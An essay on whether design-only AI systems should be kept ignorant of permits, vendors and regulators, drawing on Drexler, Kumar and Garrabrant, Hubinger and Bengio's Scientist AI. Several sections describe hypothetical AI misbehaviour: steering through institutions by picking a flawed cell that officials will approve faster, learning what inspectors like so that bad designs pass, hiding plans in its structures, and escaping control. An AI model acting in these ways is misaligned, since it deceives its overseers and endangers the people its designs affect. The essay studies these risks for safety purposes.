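# Does a Design-Only AI Need to Know How Institutions Work if People Carry Out Its Plans?

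## What a design-only system is and what human implementers add

A design-only system is an artificial intelligence that produces only designs or plans, such as the composition of an alloy or the drawings for a bridge. Human implementers, who may be individuals or the firm or agency they work for, decide whether and how to turn a design into a real object or project, and they carry out the work. The idea comes from AI safety research, where several writers have looked for ways to get useful work out of very capable systems without letting the systems act in the world.

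Drexler's (2015) technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, gives an early and detailed version of the idea. It compares two paths of development. On the dangerous path, a system gains broad knowledge of the world, develops long-range goals, makes plans of global scope and finds effective means to carry them out. On the safer path, developers teach a system only specialised knowledge, and it completes its tasks by delivering answers. For engineering, Drexler sketches a chain of separate programs. One talks with the user and exchanges drawings, and another turns the conversation into a formal and essentially physical description of the task. Others generate candidate designs from that description and test them in simulation, and a last one explains the results to the user.

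This scheme limits both what the system does and what it knows, but a system can have the first limit without the second. The *Summary of Eric Drexler's work on reframing AI safety* points out that a translation program can have broad knowledge of the world and still do nothing except translate. A design-only system could likewise have read every building code in print and still only produce designs. Some proposals therefore add a second restriction, the exclusion, which deliberately keeps institutional knowledge out of the system's training data and inputs. Institutional knowledge is knowledge of permits, vendors, contracts, finance and regulators, and of how institutions respond to requests.

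A system under the exclusion can still write an abstract plan, which states what must be achieved at each step but not through whom or by what procedure. For example, a step might be "Obtain approval from whoever is responsible for fire safety." The human implementers must then fill in the plan until every step is a concrete action that a person can take, a process called refinement.

### Four kinds of knowledge

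A project of any size draws on four kinds of knowledge, and the case for the exclusion looks different for each.

Physical principles are the most general. The laws that govern how ions move through an electrolyte are the same in Texas and in Sweden, and a system that designs batteries needs to know them.

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. For example, a technician on an electrode line can tell from the look of a wet coating that it will crack as it dries. No design file contains this skill, and a system with no restrictions might lack it too.

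Institutional facts, such as which permit a site needs, which office issues it and which firm sells a given salt, are contingent knowledge. They depend on history, and nobody can derive them from general principles. Drexler gives the example of a learner with no data on any particular language. It could not guess a language's words, because it would have no basis for producing a Chinese dictionary rather than a Klingon one. (He uses "contingent" more broadly and includes even chemistry, because it depends on measured quantities such as the electron's mass.) If developers leave institutional facts out of the system and control what information it later receives, it should stay ignorant of them.

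It is harder to classify predictions of how institutions will react, such as whether a fire marshal who has never seen this chemistry will ask for another test, or whether a supplier will raise its price once it learns that it is the only source. These predictions rest on a human model, a system's internal representation of what people want, approve of or will do. Part of a human model is contingent, but part of it follows from quite general reasoning. For example, a sole supplier can charge more, and an official who is blamed for accidents will tend to be careful. A system can still reason this way without the names of suppliers and officials. Drexler concedes that where a system receives samples of informal knowledge about the world, the extent of what it could infer "may be extraordinarily hard to judge".

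### A grid battery with a new cell chemistry

Suppose a company that builds storage projects wants a battery that delivers 10 megawatts for four hours, lasts twenty years outdoors and contains no cobalt. It gives these requirements to a design-only system, which returns a new cell chemistry, the cell's dimensions, the arrangement of cells into modules and racks, a cooling scheme and charging limits. The system also returns an abstract plan that names no supplier or office. The plan has lines such as "obtain an electrolyte salt with less than 20 parts per million of water" and "show that a fire in one rack does not spread to the next".

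The battery is imaginary, but researchers already use AI for parts of the design step. *Agentic AI and Machine Learning for Accelerated Materials Discovery and Applications* (2026) describes DRXNet, a model that learned the behaviour of one family of cathodes from more than 19,000 discharge curves, which took over five years to collect. The same review lists generative models that propose new electrodes and electrolytes. Turning such a proposal into a working battery takes the following steps.

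| Step | What someone has to know | Who supplies the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | What the project needs and can afford | The company |
| Cell and rack design | Electrochemistry, heat flow, ageing (physical principles) | The design-only system |
| Materials supplier | Who sells the salt at that purity (institutional fact); whether they will deliver on time (prediction) | Purchasing staff |
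| Manufacture | How to coat and dry an unfamiliar electrode (tacit skill) | Process engineers and technicians |
| Fire-code approval | Which tests the code demands (institutional fact); how officials will treat a new chemistry (prediction) | Fire-protection engineers and a test laboratory |
| Site permit | Zoning rules (institutional fact); likely objections (prediction) | A permitting consultant |
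| Grid connection contract | The utility's documents and timetable (institutional facts) | Connection engineers and lawyers |
| Insurance | The insurer's conditions (institutional fact) | A broker |
| Operation | Safe limits (physical principles); the signs of a failing rack (tacit skill) | The system's design, then the operators |

Fire approval in the United States shows how much the implementers contribute. According to the American Clean Power Association's *ESS Codes and Standards Overview* (2023), the relevant codes require the whole storage system to be listed under the safety standard UL 9540. That standard requires the battery to qualify under UL 1973 and the power converter under UL 1741. A separate test method, UL 9540A, examines how fire spreads in a cell, then in a module, a unit and a full installation. It has no pass or fail mark, so somebody has to judge the results.

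According to ACP's *ESS Codes and Standards Overview* (2026), NFPA 855, the fire-protection standard for stationary storage, requires UL 9540A testing, including a large-scale fire test, if a group of batteries holds more than 50 kilowatt-hours or stands less than three feet from the next group. The local authority must also approve any such arrangement. The imaginary battery holds 40 megawatt-hours, so it would need at least 800 groups with three feet between them to avoid these requirements.

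So a rule in the code directly affects the rack layout, which the system designs. The company can add the limit to the specification as a distance and a quantity of energy, without saying where either came from. That works when somebody knows the rule in advance, which is harder with a new chemistry because the code is written around existing technologies. NFPA's *Installation of Stationary Energy Storage Systems* has a chapter for electrochemical storage, another for flywheels and an annex on fire suppression for lithium-ion batteries. The local official would have less guidance for a cell outside the lithium-ion family. Burns & McDonnell's *Addressing Permitting Challenges for Battery Energy Storage Systems* advises developers to consult that official during the initial design stages.

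The remaining steps are more clerical, though they can still stop a project. For the grid connection, Kimley-Horn's *What Entitlements and Permitting Experts Understand About Battery Energy Storage Systems (BESS)* lists a site plan, a wiring diagram, an operating narrative, the UL certificates and the fire-test report, and notes that the rules differ between jurisdictions and utilities and keep changing. Electrical Trader's *Checklist for Installing BESS in Microgrids* estimates that connection and permit review for larger projects takes three to nine months, often longer than building the battery. It adds that insurers may demand wider spacing or more fire suppression than the code does. The checklist is a vendor's blog post and deserves less weight than the codes, but such a demand from an insurer would require redesigning the rack layout.

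### The same battery with a hidden flaw

In a variation of this example, a slow reaction in the new electrolyte produces a toxic gas after about six years of daily use, and the gas seeps through the seals without heat or flame. The cell still meets its specification, which covered power, duration, lifetime and the absence of cobalt. The approval tests include UL 9540A, which, as North American Clean Energy's *Greenlighting the Job* explains, evaluates the spread of fire from thermal runaway, in which a cell heats up faster than it can shed the heat. The cell in this example does well on that test, and none of the other approval tests runs long enough to reveal the gas.

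Every implementer in the table then does their job competently. Purchasing staff find the salt, the laboratory reports its results honestly, the official approves the layout, and the insurer writes the policy. Six years later, the gas reaches the people who work on the site.

This is an artefact hazard, meaning harm that comes from what a designed object does or can be turned into, whatever its designer knew or wanted. The gas is equally poisonous whether the system overlooked the reaction, a malicious user asked for it in disguised terms, or the system chose the electrolyte because of it. A different danger is steering through institutions, in which a system chooses its outputs so that the reactions of firms, officials or markets bring about a result it is optimising for. For example, if training left the system optimising for the widest possible adoption of its designs, it might choose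 a flawed cell over a sound one because it predicts that officials will approve the flawed one faster and that buyers will copy it. Unlike the leak, which requires only the chemistry and someone to build the battery, this kind of steering depends on some prediction of how people and organisations will respond.

### Which current systems come close

Some scientific models of 2025 and 2026 fit the definition fairly well, both in what they know and in what they do. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute and NVIDIA, learned from more than 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA, in 128,000 genomes. laSexta's *Una IA entrenada con 128.000 especies permite diseñar genomas o predecir enfermedades* reports that the team has already used it to design working bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Biohub (2026) trained its protein model ESMC on about 2.8 billion sequences. Researchers then used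 a companion model, ESMFold2, to design proteins that attach to five targets in cancer and immunology, and Biohub reports that the designs worked in the laboratory. Nucleotide and amino acid sequences contain no information about regulators or suppliers, so excluding knowledge of institutions would remove nothing from these models' training data.

Materials science has similar tools. *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) describes Uni-Electrolyte, which proposes battery electrolytes and checks computationally whether chemists could make them, and GNoME, which generated 2.2 million candidate crystals and marked about 380,000 as likely to be stable. Programs that place circuit blocks on a chip, such as Google's AlphaChip, also take in a technical description and return a layout. Other specialised models make predictions but do not propose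 designs. EFE's *AlphaGenome 2* (2026) reports that AlphaGenome 2, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2026, predicts what a change in DNA will do in a particular type of cell.

GPT-4b micro had a design-only role. It redesigned proteins that turn ordinary cells back into stem cells, and scientists at the company Retro Biosciences built and ran the laboratory screen, in which over 30% of its suggestions for one of the proteins outperformed the natural version. But OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025) explains that the developers started from a scaled-down GPT-4o, a general language model, to make use of its existing knowledge. GPT-4b micro may therefore have retained whatever GPT-4o had learned about regulators and contracts.

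General models now do some of this design work without conversion. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* claims that the GPT-6 family can design proteins with reasoning and ordinary code. The laboratory results, reported in Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026), are respectable, with 35 of 322 candidates (10.9%) binding to their targets. However, they come from OpenAI's own preprint, which has not been peer reviewed. In that experiment, a specialised model supplied the amino-acid sequences, and others helped choose which candidates to make. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, which relays a report in *Nature*, adds that some scientists suspect the language models of partly reproducing their training data. It also describes another researcher's test, in which Anthropic's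 Claude models predicted the sequences of little-known bacterial proteins better than specialised protein language models did.

These general models learned about institutions from the open web. The clearest demonstrations come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that puts AI agents in charge of small businesses. AP's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* (2026) describes how an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, set up electricity and internet contracts for a café in Stockholm, secured permits for food handling and outdoor seating, and opened accounts with wholesalers. This reverses the design-only arrangement, because the AI deals with the institutions and, as Fortune (2026) notes of the company's businesses, people do the physical work.

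The knowledge is patchy. For the seating permit, Mona submitted its own sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent it back for revision, according to an account by Andon Labs quoted in Willison (2026). At the company's shop in San Francisco, which a Claude model runs, people helped with the lease, and a co-founder says in SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) that the agent sometimes struggled with permits. The café has not prospered either, and *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports fewer than ten purchases on most days. But a model that can find the right office, fill in the form and respond to a rejection already has much of the knowledge that the exclusion is supposed to keep out.

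Anyone who wants the exclusion today must therefore use a narrow scientific model or train a general one on filtered data. Narrow models are still ahead on some tasks, such as predicting the complete structure of a protein. If general models overtake them there too, the exclusion will mean giving up the best available model for design.

### Usefulness and safety are separate questions

People debating the exclusion often confuse the question of usefulness with the question of safety. The system is useful if people can turn its plans into a working battery without too much delay and redesign. Whether the exclusion makes the system safer depends on which harms require institutional knowledge.

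An answer to one question does not settle the other. If the purchasing staff, fire engineers and lawyers can fill every gap in the plan, the exclusion has done the company very little harm, but the same people will bring the leaking cell into service just as smoothly. If they cannot fill the gaps, nobody builds the leaking cell or the sound one.

Drexler argues only that engineering systems of his design could run without a substantial risk of problems from "strong AI agency", meaning a system that pursues its own plans in the world. His claim covers the risk that a system steers through institutions, but not the risk that it designs a bad electrolyte. He also allows that a system built to his template could still carry unacceptable risks from agency, because reasoning from ends to means forms a continuum that includes both circuit design and strategic planning.

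## The case for leaving permits, vendors and contracts to people

The case for the exclusion starts from the difference between being able to learn something and having learned it. A newborn can learn Chinese or English but knows neither. Drexler would likewise start with AI systems that can learn but have not yet been taught, and let developers decide what to teach them.

Drexler's report assumes that AI systems can improve other AI systems with no obvious limit, and that people cannot read what those systems have learned. It also assumes that commercial pressure guarantees somebody will use them, and that nobody has a full solution to the dangers of a superintelligent agent. As an interim measure, Drexler proposes having a capable system write the smallest program that can still learn. He calls this intelligence distillation. (The MDL in his title stands for minimum description length,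 the length of the shortest description of a thing.) The small program is tested on how well it performs after studying a suitable curriculum, so including any fact the curriculum could supply makes the program longer than necessary.

Vocabulary, for example, is bulky and easy to teach again, so distillation would drop it. Drexler expects the remaining knowledge to fall within the formal sciences, such as mathematics and logic. Of the academic disciplines he lists, the distilled learner would lack economics, business, law and public administration, as well as chemistry and physics. Developers would have to reteach chemistry and physics to any copy that will design batteries.

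### Metering knowledge and restarting each task

Drexler uses the term "knowledge metering" for controlling what information enters a system. Developers give each copy of the empty learner a curriculum limited to one specialty. A battery specialist would study electrochemistry and heat flow but would never see a permit application. People can audit the curriculum even if they cannot read the resulting network, which matters a good deal if the systems are as opaque as Drexler assumes.

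Tasks also carry information. The system could infer something about the site from a specification that mentions desert heat and dust, and a lot about the customers from ten years of specifications. Drexler therefore proposes that developers save the system's state after training and start every task from that saved copy, so that it keeps nothing from earlier jobs. He calls this checkpoint/restart. He points out that it also has ordinary engineering benefits, because a system that always starts from the same state behaves consistently and is easier to debug.

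A looser policy would let the system keep its results, but only in a compact standard form such as a theorem, a circuit or a mechanical configuration. Developers could also distil a specialist again after teaching it, this time removing its ability to learn.

Current practice partly matches Drexler's proposal. A language model normally starts each conversation from the same trained weights, unless its developer adds memory. But nobody meters a general model's training data in anything like Drexler's sense.

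### The engineering system, part by part

The appendix to Drexler's report describes the chain of engineering programs mentioned earlier. The table lists the chain's parts and adds what each might do for the imaginary grid battery.

| Component | Its job | In the battery project |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-and-sketch bot | Discusses requirements with the user, in words and drawings, within one engineering field | Asks whether "outdoors" includes desert heat |
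| Specification generator | Turns the discussion into a formal, essentially physical description | Records power, duration, lifetime and temperature range, and bars cobalt |
| Specification explainer | Translates physical descriptions back for the user and reports requirements that are ambiguous, inconsistent or impossible | Reports that the racks cannot fit on the plot at the required spacing |
| Design generators | Propose candidates, sometimes starting from earlier solutions | Propose electrolytes, cells and rack layouts |
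| Design evaluators | Score each candidate against physical constraints and performance measures | Reject a rack that overheats in its fifth hour |
| Simulation server | Runs physical models for the evaluators | Computes the heat flow through a rack |
| Curator and catalogue | Store designs that are new and perform well | Keep the cooling scheme for later projects |

The bot is the only component that talks with people, and it needs to know the user's language and preferences. In Drexler's design, this outer layer does none of the engineering. In a more general diagram, he labels the component between the users and the specialists a translator and filter. So if a company engineer complained to the bot about the fire marshal, the bot could pass only a minimum distance and a maximum quantity of energy to the design generators.

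The exclusion therefore covers only the inner components, since a bot that discusses requirements with people needs at least a rough model of what they want. The only long-term memory is the catalogue, which holds designs. How much a clever system could infer from a long series of distances and quantities is a separate problem.

### Why a specific plan needs specific facts

Drexler's central argument is about what a system would need in order to plan against the outside world. It has five steps:

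1. A plan consists of information, so a system that has a plan must contain that information.
2. A plan that is both specific and aimed at the outside world must contain a large amount of contingent knowledge, such as names, places and rules.
3. Nobody can derive contingent knowledge from general principles.
4. Distillation removes this knowledge, and metering and restarts keep it from coming back.
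5. A system under these controls therefore has no such plan and cannot form one.

Drexler uses the argument mainly to show that distillation would delete a system's existing plans. The claim that the system could not form new plans depends on his further point that suitable limits on later inputs can keep it from learning the missing facts.

The argument applies well to permits and vendors. Suppose a thousand firms might sell the electrolyte salt and the system has no information about any of them. Picking out one particular firm takes about ten bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 1,000), which electrochemistry cannot supply. If a plan depends on twenty independent choices of this size, a blind guess gets all of them right once in 10^60 attempts. Superintelligence does not improve these odds, because better reasoning cannot replace the missing data.

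However, the second step covers only specific plans. A system could write "find the official who decides, and learn what he worries about" without knowing any contingent facts, and the people carrying out the plan would fill in the name. The argument gives good reason to think that an ignorant system cannot manage a scheme by itself. It gives much weaker reason where people complete the plan, and none where the danger lies in the object, as with a fusion generator whose drawings also help someone build a weapon.

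Drexler considers a different objection, that a hostile system might hide a plan inside structures it needs for its work. He answers that distillation would produce new, compact structures with the same function, and that "Needlessly complex structures need not be understood to be discarded." He also thinks developers can avoid this situation by working from an early checkpoint. This assumes that the ability to improve AI systems appears before dangerous agency, or that developers can redo development so that it does. He offers no experiment to support this assumption, and a system that was already scheming would be a poor choice to carry out the distillation.

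He also acknowledges that it can be hard to judge how much a system could work out from what developers teach it. He expects that keeping language, politics and geophysics out of a narrow specialist's training will require care, though he does not think it will always be difficult.

The other weakness is that people could assemble safe components into a risky system. Drexler concludes that his techniques cannot ensure safety by themselves, because a combination of specialists might have capabilities that none of them has alone and that nobody has effectively constrained. The battery company could do this by accident if it replaced the chat-and-sketch bot with a general language model and gave that model web access and an email account. The combined system could then approach suppliers and permit offices, much as the agent at the Stockholm café did, even though the design generators would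 contain no more information about institutions than before.

### Approval as evidence

A system that could never carry out a scheme might still produce designs that mislead the people who check them. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Thoughts on Human Models* that people's approval of a design is more informative when the system that designed it knows little about people.

They imagine an AI that designs the mass transit system for a new city. Its developers run it on invented city data, and then on stranger invented data to see whether it copes with unfamiliar conditions. The designs look reasonable and come with metrics and supporting arguments. Should the developers now run it on the real city and build the result?

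Kumar and Garrabrant think the answer depends heavily on whether the system has a human model. They distinguish what people want on reflection from the procedures people use to judge whether they are getting it, such as looking at a proposal and approving it. A human model, as they use the term, captures the judging procedures. A system that has one can produce designs that suit the judges, who are likely to miss the difference when a design looks better than it is. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject. The student's score is then a weaker measure of how well they know the subject, and a very high score is especially doubtful.

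They give the argument in words, but it is easy to put into symbols. Let G mean that a design is good and L that it looks good to the people who check it. Bayes' rule gives:

P(G | L) = P(L | G) P(G) / [P(L | G) P(G) + P(L | not G) P(not G)]

A human model is dangerous mostly because it can raise P(L | not G), the chance that a bad design looks good. Suppose half of all candidate designs are good and a good one passes inspection 90% of the time. If bad designs pass 10% of the time, a design that passes has a 90% chance of being good. If the system has learned what inspectors like, so that its bad designs pass 80% of the time, that chance falls to 53%. These figures are only an illustration, and nobody knows how much a human model would raise the pass rate of bad designs.

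For the grid battery, the argument matters most where approval depends on judgement, as with the UL 9540A fire test. If the system has no information about what reassures a fire engineer, a reassuring result is fairly good evidence that the rack is safe. The argument does not help with the six-year gas leak, which inspectors would miss either way.

A weaker form of the problem remains even without a human model. When inspectors reject a flawed design, the developers debug the system and try again, and over many rounds this tends to favour versions whose flaws the inspectors miss. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation. They worry about it less because it acts only when people audit and revise the system, whereas a system with a human model can optimise for approval while producing each design.

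They also expect ordinary software bugs to do less damage in a system that knows little about people. If a bug made the system maximise some objective without limit, they would rather the objective concerned abstract puzzles than human preferences, where a reversed sign could be disastrous. A system that can predict people accurately is also close to being able to manipulate them.

This is a case against human models, so it supports some parts of the exclusion more than others. A system could know every permit form in Texas without knowing what an inspector finds convincing, or understand inspectors very well without knowing any forms. The argument therefore gives a strong reason to exclude predictions of how officials will react, but much less reason to withhold facts such as the address of the permit office.

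Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it is unclear how to put a system without human models to good use. Their own example shows how hard it is to leave people out, since a description of a transit system already contains information about its riders.

### STEM AI

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a plan, called "STEM AI", for developing AI that avoids modelling humans. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to check that its computation stays within those subjects. Hubinger expects such a model to be much less able to trick people than a system with a detailed model of human behaviour.

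He does not expect the training objective to be safe in itself. He thinks that, in the limit of very high capability, the models best at solving STEM problems would probably come into conflict with people, because resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. He therefore relies on preventing that kind of optimisation from arising during training. The sandbox helps prevent it but is no guarantee, since a model that considers only STEM problems could still create another model that considers the outside world.

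Hubinger thinks developers could deal with this by trying to stop any goal-directed search from developing inside the model, or by trying to ensure that every such search is aimed only at the present answer. He hopes either would be easier if the system did not model humans, because a system that models an agent is more likely to become agent-like.

Confining the system to technical problems narrows its uses, which Hubinger calls perhaps one of the proposal's biggest sticking points. He still thinks that a system limited to problems such as protein folding or nanotechnology could bring larger economic gains than any other kind of advanced AI. In 2020 he left open how well machine learning would do on science compared with language. General language models have since begun to compete with specialised scientific models.

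Hubinger also points out that STEM AI could not help researchers align other AI systems with human wishes, because its safety depends on not thinking about humans. It might speed up technology, including the technology for building more powerful AI, without making that AI any safer. He suggests concentrating it on work that could help alignment indirectly, such as emulating a human brain on a computer, but doubts that this would help much. A company that only wants a battery can ignore this objection, but it is serious for anyone who hopes that design-only systems will give researchers time to solve the wider alignment problem.

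### Allowing the economy but not politics

Supporters of restricted systems disagree about how much a system should be allowed to know. In online discussions, some consider technology about as safe a subject as the game of Go. They think knowledge of the human economy might be acceptable too, but they would exclude politics and social life. A much stricter standard from the same discussions would admit only training data that would be equally likely in a universe with different physics and inhabitants. The two standards are hard to reconcile, because the human economy depends on human bodies and real chemistry.

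In *Bounded AI might be viable*, a 2025 post from the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz describes a system capable enough to deliver large benefits in one domain but too weak elsewhere to escape control. According to the post, training a system for drug research need not include the knowledge of politics or society that would help it persuade people, although such restrictions might require progress in AI governance. Mateusz cites AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as an existing example of a powerful system within such bounds.

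One of the post's examples is a laboratory assistant that looks for drug candidates and tests them on cells or organoids. It is allowed to read the scientific literature, search the web and design experiments, but not to have a good model of human psychology or social dynamics, or enough skill with computers to copy itself elsewhere. An outside party must check each experiment for safety before the assistant runs it.

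These rules would let in a good deal of institutional knowledge, since an assistant that searches the web will come across suppliers, prices and regulators. Mateusz worries more about what a system could do with people than about which facts it has read. He is probably right to, because a list of salt suppliers is not much use for manipulation unless the system can also predict how the suppliers will behave.

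For the battery, a line between economics and politics would divide institutional knowledge. The AI would be allowed to know the price of the salt but not the likely objections at a zoning hearing. A supply contract involves both kinds of knowledge, because its terms reflect market prices and what each party expects the other to do if deliveries stop. The post also stresses that the effects that matter come from the joint system, meaning the model and everything connected to it. In a design-only arrangement, that surely includes the human implementers, who know about both the price and the hearing.

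### Scientist AI: safety without ignorance

Scientist AI, a prominent proposal for a non-agentic system, instead lets the system learn about people. Yoshua Bengio's group is developing it at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero launched in June 2025 with $40 million in initial philanthropic funding. Canada is now contributing 150 million Canadian dollars and Germany has announced 100 million euros, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*.

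*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the safety argument for the system's central component, the Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true given a fixed body of evidence. Before training, a separate process sorts that evidence and records most text as claims that somebody made. The Predictor can therefore learn from "a supplier said the salt is dry" without treating that claim as true, but it has to explain why the supplier said so.

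The argument for safety depends on what training rewards. Developers must never select a version of the Predictor based on what its answers cause after release. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariant training. The Predictor may learn how officials think, how people deceive each other and even what effect its own answers will have, but training never rewards it for causing those effects. If officials later reject a battery it assessed, developers may include the rejection as an observation in the data for a later training run, but may not use it to correct the current one.

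LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes a system in which separate code that people can audit would handle searches and tool use. A guardrail would use the Predictor's own estimates of harm to identify and withhold answers that are too risky.

The main mathematical result is an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose use behind the guardrail would make some serious harm more likely than a set threshold allows:

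P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

All possible Predictors are sorted into bands by their training loss, which measures how far they are from the honest answer. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training favours some over others. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

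Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors across different questions. They expect C to be small because training contains no signal that points towards those errors. Both claims are plausible, but neither is based on measurement. The paper specifies what sorting the evidence must achieve but does not supply a finished algorithm for it.

If the argument holds, we no longer need to keep the Predictor ignorant of institutions for fear that it will steer through them. It could know every permit rule in Texas and forecast what the fire marshal will say, and faster approval would still not make it prefer the flawed cell. But a user could ask which of two cells officials will approve faster and build that one even if it is worse. The paper's guarantee doesn't cover such misuse, agents that people build on top of the Predictor, or mistakes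 caused by too little data, which could easily include the leaking electrolyte.

Scientist AI therefore weakens the claim that ignorance is necessary, but a developer who doubts the estimates of C and R might still want the exclusion as a second barrier. The exclusion would make the Predictor less useful as a guardrail, though, because that role depends partly on foreseeing what people will do.

### Divided knowledge in markets and software

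Another argument for leaving permits to people does not depend on any theory of dangerous AI. Drexler's precedents for building broad abilities out of narrow specialists include market economies and modular software. Each has a classic account of why its parts can work without most of the information the others use.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against central economic planning. He conceded that a well-chosen body of experts might command scientific knowledge, but argued that an economy also depends on "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", which is scattered among individuals. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which opportunities will be gone by next week. Such facts change daily, and statistics leave them out. Hayek concluded that a planner has to leave decisions that depend on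 them to the "man on the spot".

The battery company's purchasing staff know things like which supplier has spare capacity this month and which one always delivers late. Even an AI that had read the whole internet would lack much of this knowledge, so keeping institutional knowledge from a design-only AI takes away less than it seems to. Permit rules are different because governments publish them and an AI could read them.

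Hayek also explains how people with local knowledge can work together without sharing all of it. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economise on it without knowing whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. A design-only system could likewise receive the price of each salt and choose a cheaper electrolyte without knowing who sells them. This is probably the best argument for giving the system economic data, because a price contains what the designer needs and very little about the people behind it.

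Permits have no equivalent of a price, which would pass information to the designer automatically. When an official rejects a layout, somebody has to work out which physical property caused the refusal. Hayek's man on the spot also makes decisions, but the exclusion is sometimes described as if people would only fill in forms. Implementers who know that the site will flood or the supplier will fail need the authority to change the design.

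The corresponding idea in software is information hiding. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) compared two ways of dividing a small indexing program into modules. The program takes lines of text, makes new versions of each line by repeatedly moving its first word to the end, and lists all the versions alphabetically. The conventional division has one module for each processing step, and the modules share a format for storing the lines. If programmers change that format, they have to change every module.

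In the other division, each module hides one design decision from the rest. One module handles storage, and the others call it to get a particular character in a particular word. Programmers can then change the storage format by editing only that module. The connections between modules are also simpler, so separate groups can start work sooner.

Parnas gives a good reason to put permits and vendors behind an interface, since fire codes and supplier lists change far more often than electrochemistry does. If the design system receives the fire code only as numbers, a new edition requires another run with different numbers but no retraining. However, Parnas hides decisions to make programs easier to change, and it does no harm if a programmer reads another module's code. Under the exclusion, it might do harm if the design system learned what was behind the interface, so developers would have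 to enforce a separation that software engineers can treat as a convenience.

Parnas's evidence is modest. A good programmer could write the whole indexing program within a week or two, and he had tried the second division in undergraduate class projects. He also found a mistake in his own interface. It fixed the order of the rearranged lines, which the other modules did not need, and so ruled out some better versions of the program.

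That interface was for a tiny program, and its designer understood both sides of it. The battery company has to settle its interface before anyone knows which chemistry the system will propose, so the specification may have no way to record a fire marshal's objection to the electrolyte itself.

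## The case that a useful design needs to know the institutions

New York City's fire department (FDNY) can reject a battery because of its electrolyte. Under FDNY's *Energy Storage System (ESS) Equipment Approval and Installation Guide* (2025), manufacturers need a Certificate of Approval to sell almost any stationary battery in the city. Outdoor units of 2 kilowatt-hours or less are exempt. The manufacturer submits the UL test reports, a full-scale fire test, a hazard analysis and a description of the chemistry. An examiner then approves the product, asks for corrections or sends a Letter of Denial. One ground for denial is that the "product chemistry" is not safe enough for the city.

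If the company in the battery example wanted to build in Brooklyn, a permit denial would delay the project and could also mean the company needed a different cell, even if it had filled in every form perfectly. In cases like this, permits and suppliers help determine which design is best, so it is hard to leave considering them until the design is finished.

### When a rule changes the best design

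A company can comply with many rules by spending time and money, without changing the electrolyte. For example, pv magazine's *‘New York model’ for safety* (2025) reports that New York State's new fire codes make developers pay for an independent review of each project and for intensive training of first responders. A credentialed person must also oversee the site every day.

Other rules change how designs compare. FDNY's *Outdoor Stationary Storage Battery Systems* (2019) sets minimum distances between batteries and things like streets and building openings. The department can shorten them if full-scale tests show little hazard, or lengthen them if the manufacturer has not addressed a hazard. Suppose cell A stores 10% more energy per rack than cell B but burns more fiercely, so that only 80 racks of A fit on a plot that would hold 100 racks of B. A system that knows only the electrochemistry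 would choose A, even though the plot would then store 12% less energy than it would with B.

The rules also change. A rule from the NYC Department of Buildings on batteries inside buildings "makes indoor installations viable", which allows designs that were previously not worth considering.

Suppliers can have the same effect. The plan for the imaginary battery calls for a salt with less than 20 parts per million of water. If the only available supplier sells it at 50, the company has to add a drying step or use an electrolyte that tolerates more water. The second option may be cheaper, though the cell might perform slightly worse. The choice of finished batteries can be narrow too. Energy-Storage.news' *Sungrow gets key BESS certifications* described the products with FDNY approval as "just a handful" when the manufacturer Sungrow gained approval. FDNY's list for September 2026 marks some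 products' approval as expired. A company in a hurry might do best to give up on a new cell and find a good way to arrange approved products.

Let F be the set of designs that work physically and A the set that the company can get approved and supplied. The company wants the best design in both F and A, but a system under the exclusion looks for the best design in F. If that design is not in A, the refusal may be little help in deciding where to look next.

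The company could ask for ten designs and let its fire engineers choose. If each had an independent 10% chance of approval, at least one would pass about 65% of the time. But a system that ranks designs by performance may well return ten variations on the same electrolyte. All ten would fail together if the examiner rejected that electrolyte, so the chance of getting any design approved would still be 10%. Asking for ten unrelated chemistries would help, although some would perform worse.

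A supporter of the exclusion would answer that people should translate the rules into physical constraints, as they can with the spacing between racks. That works for much of the approval process, because a simulation can estimate how a fire spreads, but not for a standard like "sufficiently safe", which has no numerical threshold. To design for that standard, the system would have to predict what the examiner will accept, which is the kind of institutional knowledge with the strongest case for exclusion.

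### Google Maps and the debate over tool AI

In a well-known exchange in 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. A tool, in this sense, is an AI that returns options and leaves the choice to people. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012) reproduces this part of his critique.

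His example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky describes a tool as a program with two steps:

1. Calculate which action would maximise some quantity, using a fixed set of data.
2. Summarise the calculation for the user, including the likely results and the other good options.

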